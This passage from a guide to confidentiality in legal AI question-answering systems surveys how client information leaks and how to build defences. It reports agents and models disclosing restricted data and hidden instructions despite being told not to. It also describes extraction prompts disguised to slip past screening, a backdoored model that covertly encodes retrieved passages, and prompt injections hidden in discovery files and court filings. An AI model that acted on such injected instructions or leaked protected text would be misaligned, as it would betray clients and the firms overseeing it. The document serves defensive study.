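Vendors usually answer questions about security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a firm should check whether the vendor included them. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it much better evidence.

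An ISO 27001 certificate is evidence that a vendor has a system for identifying security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. It normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The vendor defines which parts of its business the certificate covers and lists its chosen controls in a separate document.

Neither one establishes that a vendor complies with the GDPR or section 43e. Auditors do not normally test whether clever questions can get the model to reveal one client's documents, or whether text hidden in a contract can mislead it. A SOC 2 report may also leave out the model provider's controls, and it lists measures that customers must take themselves, typically including access rules for each matter. The vendor in the merger example could therefore have an excellent report even if the buyer's team reads the competitor's agreement because the firm put it in the wrong collection.

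A firm should ask for the full SOC 2 report, including any failures the auditor found, and the scope of the ISO certificate. It then needs its own evidence for anything those documents don't cover.

| Obligation | Who bears it | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground, compatible purpose and minimal data (GDPR) | Law firm as controller | Record of processing, written weighing of interests, list of documents kept out of the index |
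| Processor contract (GDPR, Article 28) | Law firm and vendor | Signed contract, current list of sub-processors |
| Security and breach notice (GDPR, Articles 32 to 34) | Law firm and vendor | Access rules for each matter, test results, incident log |
| Impact assessment where risk is high (GDPR, Article 35) | Law firm | Dated assessment, updated when the system changes |
| Protection for transfers abroad (GDPR) | Law firm and the company sending the data | Framework membership or standard clauses, with an assessment of foreign law |
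| Secrecy of suppliers (Germany, sections 203 and 43e) | Lawyer, vendor and subcontractors | Text-form undertakings with the criminal-law warning, check of protection abroad |
| High-risk duties for court tools (EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | Provider, with lighter duties for the court | Technical documentation, logs, record of human oversight |
| Protection of patient information (US, HIPAA) | Client, law firm as business associate, and vendor | Business associate agreements along the whole chain, security risk analysis |
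| Data security and breach notice (US states) | Law firm, and vendors that hold the data | Written security programme, vendor contracts, copies of notices |
| Outside-counsel guidelines (contract) | Law firm | Client's written approval, matching settings for each matter |

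## How can client information leak from the system?

Client information can leak from a legal question-answering system in several ways, including through malicious questions and documents, which security audits rarely cover. Some leaks happen without an attacker. The danger of the others depends on what access the attacker must already have, such as a login, a stolen copy of the database or a view of the network. Many of the most alarming figures come from laboratory tests in which the researchers gave themselves that access.

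### Retrieval across an ethical wall

In the merger example, the associate is an authorised user asking a legitimate question, and the software works as intended. Only access rules keep the competitor's clause out of her results, and such rules tend to fail for ordinary reasons.

A QA system that copies a firm's documents into its own index must also copy the permissions, even if they are set correctly in the firm's document system. If it updates that copy only overnight, a lawyer who leaves a client's team at noon can still search that client's files until the next morning. The link between the two systems may also run under an administrator's account, because that is easier to set up, and the index then takes in every client's files. One wrong setting can also expose files to people who shouldn't see them. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* explains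 that users of Vincent AI, vLex's legal research assistant, choose whether a collection of documents is visible to the whole organisation or only to authorised individuals.

Memory features can carry client information across an ethical wall even when the system runs no search. *Position* warns that a model that remembers earlier chats may misjudge when an old detail belongs in a new answer. A lawyer who once asked about a competitor's deal and has since changed teams might find its terms in a draft for another client.

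A firm also cannot rely on the model to withhold information it should not repeat. *Position* cites a 2023 benchmark in which GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 57 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but the ethical wall is usually recorded only in the firm's own records, not in the competitor's agreement.

When a system shows an authorised user client information they should not see, the leak seldom becomes public. The log shows an authorised user receiving an answer, so the firm cannot report a leak until it recognises whose information the answer contained. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

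### Copying the database through questions

A failed information barrier may release a passage or two, but a user can also deliberately try to copy the whole document store. Each query in such an attack combines words on a topic, which steer the search towards certain passages, with an instruction to the model to repeat what the search found. The attacker needs only a login, or just the chat window if the tool is public, and does not have to know which model or search method the system uses.

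In *LeakDojo* (May 2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared six published attacks under the same conditions, with 200 queries per attack. They built their own retrieval systems around four collections: scientific papers, medical texts, financial questions and answers, and emails from the energy company Enron. They tested six models on all four collections and eight more on the medical one only. Each score in the main comparison averages results from three versions of the retrieval system.

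The best result was 88.3 per cent, on the Enron emails with Google's Gemini-3-flash. The researchers calculated this as a share of the most passages the attack could have retrieved, not of all the emails. That maximum is the number of queries multiplied by the number of passages the system retrieves for each. If a system retrieves ten passages per query, 200 queries can retrieve at most 2,000, and the best attack would obtain 1,766 of them. For a law firm with five million passages in its index, that is about 0.04 per cent.

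Two hundred questions will not extract all of a large firm's files. But the attacks in these tests were designed to extract as wide a range of material as possible, whereas someone who wanted a competitor's deal terms would aim every question at them and might need only one passage.

The same attack on the same emails scored 6.8 per cent with a different model, DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues explained the gap by measuring retrieval and repetition separately. The search retrieved 88 per cent of the maximum possible number of different passages for Gemini and 75 per cent for DeepSeek. But Gemini repeated retrieved text in response to every query, while DeepSeek did so for only 12 per cent of queries. Multiplying the two figures gives 88 per cent for Gemini and 9 per cent for DeepSeek, close to the attack's actual scores. The same calculation roughly predicted the leakage in the other experiments.

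However, another of the six attacks, with a differently worded instruction, took 64.4 per cent from DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, losing 83.2 per cent to the attack that DeepSeek-V3 mostly withstood and 3.3 per cent to the other. A firm that tests its system with a single attack therefore learns very little about how well the system resists the others.

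Models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions also leaked more often. This is probably because the attack is itself an instruction. Developers train models to do exactly what a user asks, and a request to repeat the sources looks much like a lawyer's request to quote a clause. The correlation is moderate (r = 0.578), so instruction-following accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. With so few models, other differences such as safety training could explain part of the correlation.

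A firm could hardly solve this by choosing a model that follows instructions less closely, because lawyers need exact quotations. The researchers found a similar conflict in the design of the retrieval system. Systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved text leaked more. Summarising the passages before the model saw them cut the leakage sharply but made the answers less faithful to the sources. A component that rephrases each question to widen the search helped even crude attacks extract more data.

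In a smaller test on the financial collection with DeepSeek-V3, a second model screened the incoming questions and reduced five of the six attacks to below 1 per cent. The researchers then disguised the instruction as an ordinary reasoning task and reached 59.6 per cent despite the screening. When they also filtered the answers, the best attack still reached 30 per cent.

An earlier study, *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), measured how much of a whole database an attack could extract. The database held 1,000 medical conversations, and the system could retrieve ten per query. The attack software automatically searched for a wording that worked, then alternated between sampling the database at random and looking for entries similar to those it had already found. In about 300 queries, it extracted 34 per cent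 of the database from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 46 and 49 per cent from systems built on three other models.

These systems had instructions not to disclose their sources. The instructions stopped most of the older attacks the researchers tried but made almost no difference to their new one. When the researchers ran the new attack on the models without a database, they obtained nothing, so the text it had extracted came from the database and not from the models' training.

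All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. They are also not comparable with those in *LeakDojo*. The best result, 494 of the store's 1,000 entries, would score only about 16 per cent on that scale, because 300 queries could return up to 3,000 entries.

Both teams attacked systems they had built themselves, so their results show that extraction is possible, not that anyone has done it to a law firm. Inside a firm, the most likely attacker is an employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password. That person can often open the documents directly, so extraction gives them something new only where the index doesn't enforce an ethical wall. A legal-aid organization with a public intake chatbot is more exposed, because any stranger can ask the chatbot 300 questions. If the chatbot's document store holds past clients' stories, it may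 be about as small as the one in the 2025 test.

### A model that someone has tampered with

Extraction becomes easier if the attacker also supplied the model. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attacker who trains an open model to behave normally until a question contains a secret signal. The model then returns the retrieved passages in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. The attacker offers the model on a sharing site or sells it as a customised product, then waits for somebody to connect it to private files.

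The researchers tested three small models, of about three billion parameters each, on medical conversations, company emails and program code. In 58 to 100 per cent of attempts, the decoded text overlapped substantially with the retrieved documents, which counted as success. The tampered models answered ordinary questions about as well as clean ones, so a firm trying one out would have no reason to suspect it. Three methods of detecting leaks lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with up to 100 points for a cruder version of the attack that copied the passages word for word. Further training on clean data did not remove the behaviour.

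The attacker needs a victim who installs the model and a way to put questions to the finished system. The risk is small for a firm that uses a major provider's model through an established vendor. It is greater for an organisation that downloads a small model to keep everything inside the office, as several public defenders in the earlier interviews wanted, and then lets outsiders use it. If only staff can ask questions, the attacker also needs an inside account. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory attack, not a real incident, but a firm that runs its own model should still find out who trained it.

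### Recovering text from embeddings

Harvey's engineers advise firms to guard embeddings as they guard text, mainly because an embedding can often be turned back into the text it represents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a 2023 study by John Morris and three colleagues, describes a program that guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one, corrects the guess and repeats. The program recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly, but was less precise on longer ones.

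Law firms usually index longer passages than that, so an attacker would probably recover a rough version of a clause, not its exact wording. Even a rough version can reveal confidential information if it includes a party's name and a percentage. *Position* notes that researchers have also studied, since at least 2020, how to infer sensitive facts from embeddings without reconstructing the text.

To recover text from embeddings, an attacker must first obtain them through a break-in, a misplaced backup or a dishonest employee. The 2023 method also requires the attacker to be able to run the same embedding model. An attacker who has the embeddings may not need the technique, because retrieval databases often store the text alongside them. The technique matters most when a vendor keeps only the embeddings and tells customers that this data is anonymous.

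### Hidden instructions in an opponent's document

An opponent in litigation can reliably get documents into a firm's system through discovery, in which each side may hand over thousands of files for the other to upload and search. One of those files could contain a prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for an instruction, in white type on a white page, where a lawyer would not see it. When a search retrieves that page, the hidden text enters the prompt next to passages from the firm's own files.

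In November 2025 a Louisiana appeals judge raised the possibility, as a thought exercise, that litigants would hide instructions to AI in court filings. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, describe two attempts within the next nine months. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction telling the court's AI to treat their filing lightly. Screening software caught the text before the model read it, and the court fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000. In July a man representing himself in Connecticut hid a similar message in a motion. The court did not use AI on filings, and Judge Walter Spader noticed the text on a printout. He ordered the man to file on paper and in person from then on.

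Stealing information through an AI is harder than slanting its output, because the answer appears on the lawyer's screen, where the opponent cannot see it, so the attacker needs a way to send the information out. *Position* adopts a rule from the software developer Simon Willison, who considers three conditions dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and communication with the outside world. A legal QA system that reads documents produced by an opponent meets the first two, but it does not meet the third if it can only display plain text.

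An email assistant called Superhuman had all three. Willison wrote in January 2026 that one malicious email could make it send the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail. The assistant could load images from a Google address that also hosts forms, and the attack used this access to submit the stolen text. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

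In December 2025, PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI vendors, demonstrated a similar weakness in Vincent AI. Its researchers hid computer code in a document and presented the code as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent to list the document's quotations, the tool reproduced the code, the user's browser ran it, and a fake vLex login page covered the screen. Anyone who typed in a password would have sent it to the attacker. The researchers also got code to run each time a user reopened the saved chat. They say an attacker could have used this to take over the user's session and reach client data.

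PromptArmor did not find a way to reach other customers' data or take control of vLex's servers. It reported the flaw privately, and vLex fixed it before the findings were published. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but vLex's fix suggests that the flaw was real. PromptArmor only demonstrated the attack and reports no theft of client files. Lee and Wood put the platform's users at more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments, so an attacker would have had many potential targets.

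An opposing law firm would take a considerable risk by hiding text in a document, because the evidence would be in a numbered document that it had produced itself. The hidden text could also come from someone else, such as the author of a report in the opponent's files or of a study that a lawyer found online. Agents increase the danger because an attacker can use a tool that sends email or opens web pages to get client information out of the system.

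### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words sent between a lawyer and a legal QA system, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Most chatbots send an answer a few words at a time, which leaves a pattern in those packets. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used packet sizes to infer the topic of 55 per cent of AI assistants' answers and to reconstruct 29 per cent fairly accurately.

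In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published a related attack called Whisper Leak. They trained software to pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from unrelated ones, and tested it on 28 models. It scored above 98 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy for many of them. Several providers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, responded by adding random padding to their traffic.

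Whisper Leak is also a laboratory result. It requires an attacker who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi. The attacker must also choose the topic in advance, and could not have learned the 12 per cent cap this way. But the topic alone can be confidential. For example, a company's lenders would want to know that its lawyers had spent the week asking about insolvency.

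### Stolen passwords and ordinary web flaws

In the known cases where outsiders reached client files, older kinds of security failure exposed them. Filevine sells case-management software with AI features to law firms. On 27 October 2025, the security researcher Alex Schapiro was looking for a demo version of the software when he found a web address that answered requests without a login. He recounts in *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) that the reply contained a key with full administrator rights over a law firm's online file store. He searched the store for "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results, then stopped and told the company.

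Some of those files may not have been secret, since lawyers put the word "confidential" in the footers of routine emails, but the key also gave access to everything else. Filevine thanked Schapiro on 4 November and confirmed on 21 November that it had fixed the flaw. After talking to the company, he wrote that the problem affected one firm and a "non-production" copy of the software, which is separate from the main service. That is only partly reassuring, because the key led to the firm's real documents. He does not say whether anyone else had found the address before him.

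ComplexDiscovery's *When Your Legal Tech Vendor Gets Breached* reports that around 1 September 2025, an intruder used valid login details to copy data stores belonging to third-party partners of DocketWise, which makes case-management software for immigration lawyers. Some of these stores were part of a system used to migrate data for DocketWise and held law firms' files, including Social Security and passport numbers, medical details and account passwords. The breach affected 116,666 people. DocketWise noticed signs of it in October, confirmed its extent in February 2026 and began telling people on 3 April. It offered them two years of credit monitoring, which does little to help anyone whose asylum claim was in the stolen files.

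The intruder did not go through an AI feature, but a firm adopting a legal QA system also has to move documents in bulk. According to ComplexDiscovery, the temporary copies made during such moves often get less protection than the finished product.

LexisNexis, which sells the research assistant Protégé, confirmed a breach in March 2026. A group called FulcrumSec said it had entered on 24 February through a web application that the company had not patched for months. According to LawNext's *LexisNexis Confirms Data Breach* (2026), the group claimed 3.9 million records, including login details in readable form and the profiles of about 400,000 users, among them federal judges and their clerks. LexisNexis said the servers held mostly data from before 2020, such as names, business contacts and support tickets, and that the intruders got no active passwords, search queries or client matter information.

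LexisNexis and the attackers disagree about how serious the theft was, and the company had a motive to play it down, as the attackers did to exaggerate it. If LexisNexis is right, no client information leaked, but the stolen contacts could still help someone write a convincing phishing email to a judge's clerk.

Attackers also target law firms directly. Jones Day said in April 2026 that an outsider had reached old files of ten clients through phishing, in which a false message tricks someone into giving access (Bloomberg Law, *Jones Day Law Firm Says Hackers Accessed Some Clients' Data*, 2026). The firm notified all ten. In November, callers posing as IT staff gained access to four leading Canadian firms and stole client files, according to a Globe and Mail report quoted in Bressler's *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (2026). Law360's *Quinn Emanuel, McDermott Hit By Data Breaches* (2026)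 reports dozens of cybersecurity incidents at American firms during the year.

A legal QA system could make a stolen password more useful to a thief. Someone who gets into an associate's QA account can ask which clients are planning a sale and get a summary with references, instead of guessing which folders matter, as they would have to in an ordinary document system.

General AI services have leaked conversations on a much larger scale. *Position* lists several cases from 2025. In January, researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek with more than a million log entries, some containing chats. In February, a breach at OmniGPT, which resells access to several models, exposed over 34 million messages. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a leak at the service 302.ai in October 2026 exposed 17.6 million files,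 including private chats and business documents. If a lawyer had pasted a client's contract into one of these services, it could have leaked without anyone attacking the law firm.

### Has research concentrated on the wrong leaks?

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers focus too much on memorisation, a model's retention of its training text. They used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of leak each one addressed. Of these papers, 48.4 per cent addressed leaks of training data and 43.6 per cent addressed the direct exposure of chats, for instance when a provider suffers a breach. Only 2.0 per cent addressed leaks through retrieved documents, prompt injection and agents.

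The paper's figure of 92 per cent combines the first two groups, so it does not mean that 92 per cent of the research is about memorisation. Much of the second group covers ways to compute on encrypted text or to run a model on the user's own device. If these methods were practical, they would protect a law firm from the provider breaches that the paper warns about. The paper criticises them for sacrificing too much speed and convenience while most people keep using central services.

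The 2.0 per cent figure, about 26 papers, is also less exact than it looks. A check of 50 papers found the sorting 96 per cent accurate, but a sample of that size would contain about one paper of this kind. The count also begins in 2016, four years before the paper that introduced RAG. The group would still be small if the true number were three times as high.

None of the incidents at law firms and legal vendors described above came from memorised training data, and none of the known thefts came from a RAG extraction attack or a prompt injection. The thieves used valid passwords, phishing messages, phone calls and, according to FulcrumSec, software that had not been updated. A firm with a limited budget should guard against these methods first.

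The newer research still matters. Legal QA systems have been in use for only a few years, so there has been little time for incidents to occur, and a leak through an ordinary-looking question is much harder to notice than an attack that comes with a ransom note. Within a year of the Louisiana judge's thought exercise, people had tried prompt injection on two courts. *Position* also makes an exception to its complaint about memorisation, accepting that a model fine-tuned on a small set of documents, such as a firm's own files, can retain and repeat them.

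## How should a system be built to keep client information confidential?

In the merger example, the leak happens when the system puts the competitor's cap clause in the prompt. To prevent it, the system has to check the associate's permissions before the model receives any text. Once the model has the clause, the firm can only hope that the model leaves it out of its answer.

### Checking permissions before the model reads

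A simple system searches everything and relies on an instruction:

```
answer_by_instruction(user, question):
    passages = search(all_files, question)
    rule = "Never reveal one client's terms to another client's team."
    return model(rule, passages, question)
```

A safer system settles what the associate may read before it builds the prompt:

```
answer_with_check(user, question):
    matters = matters_open_to(user)           # copy held in the index
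    candidates = search(matters, question)    # document numbers only
    passages = []
    for each id in candidates:
        if document_system_allows(user, id):  # live check
            add text_of(id) to passages
    return model(passages, question)
```

If the system relies only on the instruction, the cap clause enters the prompt because it closely matches the question. The clause does not show that the firm has an ethical wall or which side of it the associate is on, so the model reports that one buyer accepted a 12 per cent cap. With the check, the system searches only the matters open to the associate, so the clause never enters the prompt and the model cannot reveal it, however she words the question.

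Better instructions reduce disclosures, but not enough to serve as an adequate ethical wall. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), AI agents disclosed restricted profile details through their tool calls in 20 of 30 sessions when nobody had told them about the restriction. When the instructions stated the restriction, the agents still disclosed these details in 40 of 90 sessions. With the most explicit wording, the rate was 26.7 per cent.

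People who try to extract secrets succeed even more often. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, got 296 of 363 models to reveal a code they had been instructed to protect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), more than 80 per cent of the applications on each platform leaked their hidden instructions, and about half of those that leaked had been instructed not to.

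The live check in the pseudocode matters when a permission changes after indexing. Suppose every corporate lawyer at the firm could open the competitor's agreement when it was indexed last year. The buyer hires the firm this month, and at noon that day the firm puts up the wall and removes access for the buyer's team in its document system. The index copies permissions only overnight, so when the associate asks her question at three o'clock, it still lists the competitor's matter as open to her, and the search returns the cap clause. The live check queries the document system, which denies her access, and drops the clause before it can enter the prompt.

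Commercial products work from copies of access data. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a design that writes each document's permissions into the search index when it adds the document. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Bedrock uses data it collected earlier to determine which groups a user belongs to.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) found that revocations can lag even inside the index. The researchers withdrew malicious documents from a small version of the Milvus database. Immediately after they changed the index's own filter, withdrawn items still came back in about 29 to 48 per cent of probes. When the system instead checked each item after the search, none came back.

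That result favours checking permissions after the search, the most common approach according to OpenFGA, a permissions tool. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it the weakest pattern, because the database has already released the restricted passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of queries. The figure probably counts text that reached the software before the filter removed it, not text that users saw.

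Checking permissions only after the search also makes answers worse. If eight of the ten best matches are behind a wall, the associate gets an answer based on two. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) explains how to avoid this by turning the access policy into a database filter, so the search considers only permitted documents. The pseudocode uses both methods because the filter gives stronger protection and full results, while the live check uses up-to-date permissions. To save time, a system can send all the live checks for one question together.

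### Who should set the permissions?

An access check is reliable only if the permissions it reads are correct, and a firm with a million old documents will be tempted to let a model assign those permissions. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested model-assigned permissions in *Privacy Conductor*, using an invented medical clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, which gives 2,520 possible requests. Their access gate is ordinary software that doesn't use a model. To open a patient's record, a person needs both a permitted role and an assignment to that patient, much as a lawyer should need both a login and a place on the matter team.

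When people wrote the permissions, the gate followed the policy on every request, which mainly confirms that the software worked. The researchers then had six models write the permissions, one of them in two configurations. With these permissions, the gate allowed between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 requests it should have refused, and refused between 26 and 100 (39 per cent) of the 259 it should have allowed. When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed from run to run.

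The models recognised how sensitive a document was in 78 to 86 per cent of cases, but some listed its permitted readers correctly in as few as 23 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. A document often doesn't contain the information needed to decide who may read it. For instance, the competitor's agreement was signed a year before the firm put up the wall, so it cannot mention it. A single annotator supplied the clinic's correct answers, so some of the "errors" might be reasonable disagreements, but that cannot explain why the same model gave inconsistent answers.

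Asking a model to judge access each time a user asks a question looks no better. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85 per cent accuracy this way, and its developers accept that it is not ready for use. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter outperformed it.

The people who clear conflicts and open matters should set the permissions in one place that the QA system reads. A model can still suggest which documents look sensitive. Permissions should go to matter teams rather than long lists of individuals. Microsoft warns that its Azure search service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and may not enforce entries beyond that limit.

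### Separate indexes and separate keys

Tenant isolation and the permission check both often work as filters on shared storage, so one programming mistake can expose a clause. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such mistakes over 1,000 queries. Two queries leaked another tenant's data when application code did the filtering, and none did when the PostgreSQL database filtered the rows itself. That difference is weak evidence, but filtering in the database also makes practical sense because a programmer adding a new feature cannot forget to do it.

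A filter that correctly removes forbidden records from query results can still leak their contents. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked databases that run a query over all records and then remove those the user may not see. In PostgreSQL, a query can take measurably longer when it matches hidden records. An attacker can use this delay to test whether any hidden value lies in one half of a range, then keep halving the range until only one value is left. Repeating this for other fields reconstructs whole records. Espiritu and Cash also recovered approximate text from relevance scores in two popular search engines, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

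These attacks require precise database queries, which users can rarely run through a chat window. But they work against the same kind of row filter that leaked nothing in the simulation, so that result does not show that the filter would stop a determined insider with direct access to the database.

If each matter has its own index, a search in one index cannot reach another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this the strongest form of isolation, but storage and complexity grow with every index. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that a single shared index takes less space, but the system does extra work to find results that it then has to discard.

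For a law firm, the bigger drawback of separate indexes is that they limit what the system can answer. The associate can't learn what cap the firm usually agrees to from an index containing only the buyer's files. The firm could keep one filtered index of deals it has cleared as precedents, and a separate index for each matter behind an ethical wall.

Encryption protects the stored copies. A vendor typically encrypts a firm's files with a data key and then encrypts the data key with a master key. If the firm controls the master key, the vendor's software must use the firm's key service to decrypt the data key. A thief who steals a backup then cannot read it. Revoking the master key may not end the vendor's access immediately, because a data key already in the vendor's memory may keep working until it expires.

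The firm should confirm that its encryption key also protects the embeddings, the search index and saved conversations. Specialised encryption can let a system search embeddings without exposing them. Liu and colleagues report that one such method reduced the similarity between attackers' reconstructed text and the original from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a 100-point scale.

A customer-held key would not have prevented the leak in the merger example, because the software decrypts the clause for any search that passes the permission check. The key also has no effect on text the system has already sent to an outside model.

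### Hostile text and agents

Permission checks do not stop prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a file the user is allowed to open can still contain an attacker's instructions. A legal QA system should therefore treat all retrieved text as untrusted. It can convert files to plain text, flag hidden text, mark passages in the prompt as material to analyse, and display answers without running code or loading outside images. The most dependable measure is to ensure that a model that reads an opponent's documents cannot send anything, because this works even when the model follows a hidden instruction.

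Checking only the user's permissions is not enough when the output goes to somebody else. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The assistant searches files that Alice may read but Bob may not. Hidden instructions in Bob's email make the assistant add what it finds to the draft, encoded so that a human reviewer can miss it. The researchers, from Microsoft, propose that the assistant use only documents that every participant, including the recipients, may read.

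Taken literally, that rule would make precedent research impossible, because the associate could not consult any other client's deal for a memo to the buyer. The rule suits replies that a system writes directly to outsiders. For research, the firm has to rely on a lawyer to edit the answer before it goes to the client.

An agent needs tighter limits because it chooses what to open and can send the results. In Thornton and colleagues' design, the agent has no credentials of its own and inherits exactly the permissions of the person using it. A firm can narrow these permissions further, such as to one folder for one task.

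It also needs a check on what leaves. In a test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to share everything in a staff-induction folder with a colleague. One of the three files, a spreadsheet with an innocuous name, contains pay guidance that only human resources and managers may see. The model shares all three files, and a separate program that holds the restrictions blocks it. In a harder case, the agent reads a document cleared for partners, then a confidential internal report, and then receives a request to send an outside partner a summary of both. The user may read each document, so the problem appears only at the end. The sending check therefore has to cover everything the agent has read in that session:

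```
before_sending(session, recipients):
    for each document in session.documents_read:
        for each person in recipients:
            if not may_read(person, document):
                stop and ask a lawyer
```

This will hold up some harmless messages, because an agent may have opened a restricted file without using it. A lawyer can reduce the interruptions by starting a new session for each task.

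### Planting marked documents

A firm can test a wall by planting a fake agreement behind it, with an invented company and an unusual cap such as 11.37 per cent. A tester with the buyer's team's permissions then asks about caps. The firm should look for the number in the retrieved passages and the prompt as well as in the answer, because a model that omits it once may include it the next time. A tester on the competitor's team, who has access to the agreement, should ask the same questions. If neither tester can find the number, the search is faulty and the test doesn't show whether the wall works.

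*AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a test for revoked permissions that a firm could adopt. The tester removes one user's right to search, runs a new query and confirms that the document no longer appears in the results. The index and everyone else's permissions must stay unchanged. Running the query immediately after the change and again the next morning would reveal the overnight delay in the merger example.

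Liu and colleagues say that markers of this kind can detect a leak but not prevent one. A planted document can show that a wall has failed, but a test that finds no leak shows only that the wall held for the questions tried. The firm should also keep the fake deal out of its shared precedents, or a lawyer may include its 11.37 per cent figure in a real average.

### What other defences cost in answer quality

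Vendors also offer filters that screen questions and answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works and found that confidentiality controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

Liu and colleagues ran their own test on 192 documents. In 64 to 89 per cent of cases, models without protection copied stretches of 20 tokens (about 15 words) from text they were not supposed to quote. A filter that removed any run of eight matching words stopped this copying completely. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from the open model Qwen3-8B. Such a filter would protect the wording of the competitor's clause but not the 12 per cent figure.

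Stricter filtering can make answers much less accurate. In one study the survey covers, a system discarded passages whose embeddings fell outside a safe distance from the question. This reduced copying, but it also cut the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones from 0.39 to 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match. Screening questions for signs of an attack does less damage to answers, though disguised requests got past it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Another screen blocked extraction attempts in English but leaked in 7.5 per cent of cases in Arabic and 17.5 per cent in Swahili, which is a serious gap for an immigration practice.

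Published results probably make these defences look better than they are. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported an improvement, but only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions. Only 16 considered an authorised user, who is the main concern inside a law firm. Permission checks have the better trade-off, because a correct one removes only text that the person had no right to read. A firm should add filters only after it has working permission checks.

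### Where should the system run?

All four hosting choices below need the same permission checks, and none of them on its own would have kept the competitor's clause from the associate. They differ mainly in which outsiders could read the firm's data. Costs are given in relative terms because prices depend on the firm's size and contract.

| Hosting | Who can still read the data | Cost | Models | Attacks that remain |
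|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared commercial service | Vendor and model provider, within their contracts and access rules | Lowest to start, usually a fee per user | Newest commercial models | Failed tenant isolation, breach of any company in the chain, stolen passwords, prompt injection |
| Private cloud instance | The firm's administrators, the cloud operator in limited cases, the vendor if it has support access | Higher, because one customer pays for the capacity | Commercial models that the cloud offers, or open-weight ones | Wrong settings, stolen administrator accounts, prompt injection |
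| Confidential computing | The firm and the software inside the protected machine; the operator only through an attack | Special hardware and expert setup, often little loss of speed | Mostly open-weight, unless a commercial provider offers a protected version | Physical attacks on memory, flaws in the protected software, prompt injection |
| Open-weight model on the firm's machines | The firm's administrators and anyone who breaks in | Highest at the start: hardware, maintenance and security staff | Open-weight only | Phishing, unpatched servers, a tampered model, prompt injection |

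An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The best of them are some months behind the best commercial models. That gap matters for difficult legal analysis but much less for finding the right clause.

A private instance removes the risk that another customer's search reaches the firm's files. The model may still be shared, because many private instances send prompts to a model service that the cloud operator runs for many customers. The firm therefore has to check both the instance and the model service.

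Confidential computing protects text while the model is processing it. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the machine could copy that text from memory. On a protected machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the cloud operator's software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends this protection to its graphics processors, which run the model, and to the connections between them. Before sending any data, the firm's software requests attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the program running on it. If the report doesn't match the expected program, the software sends nothing.

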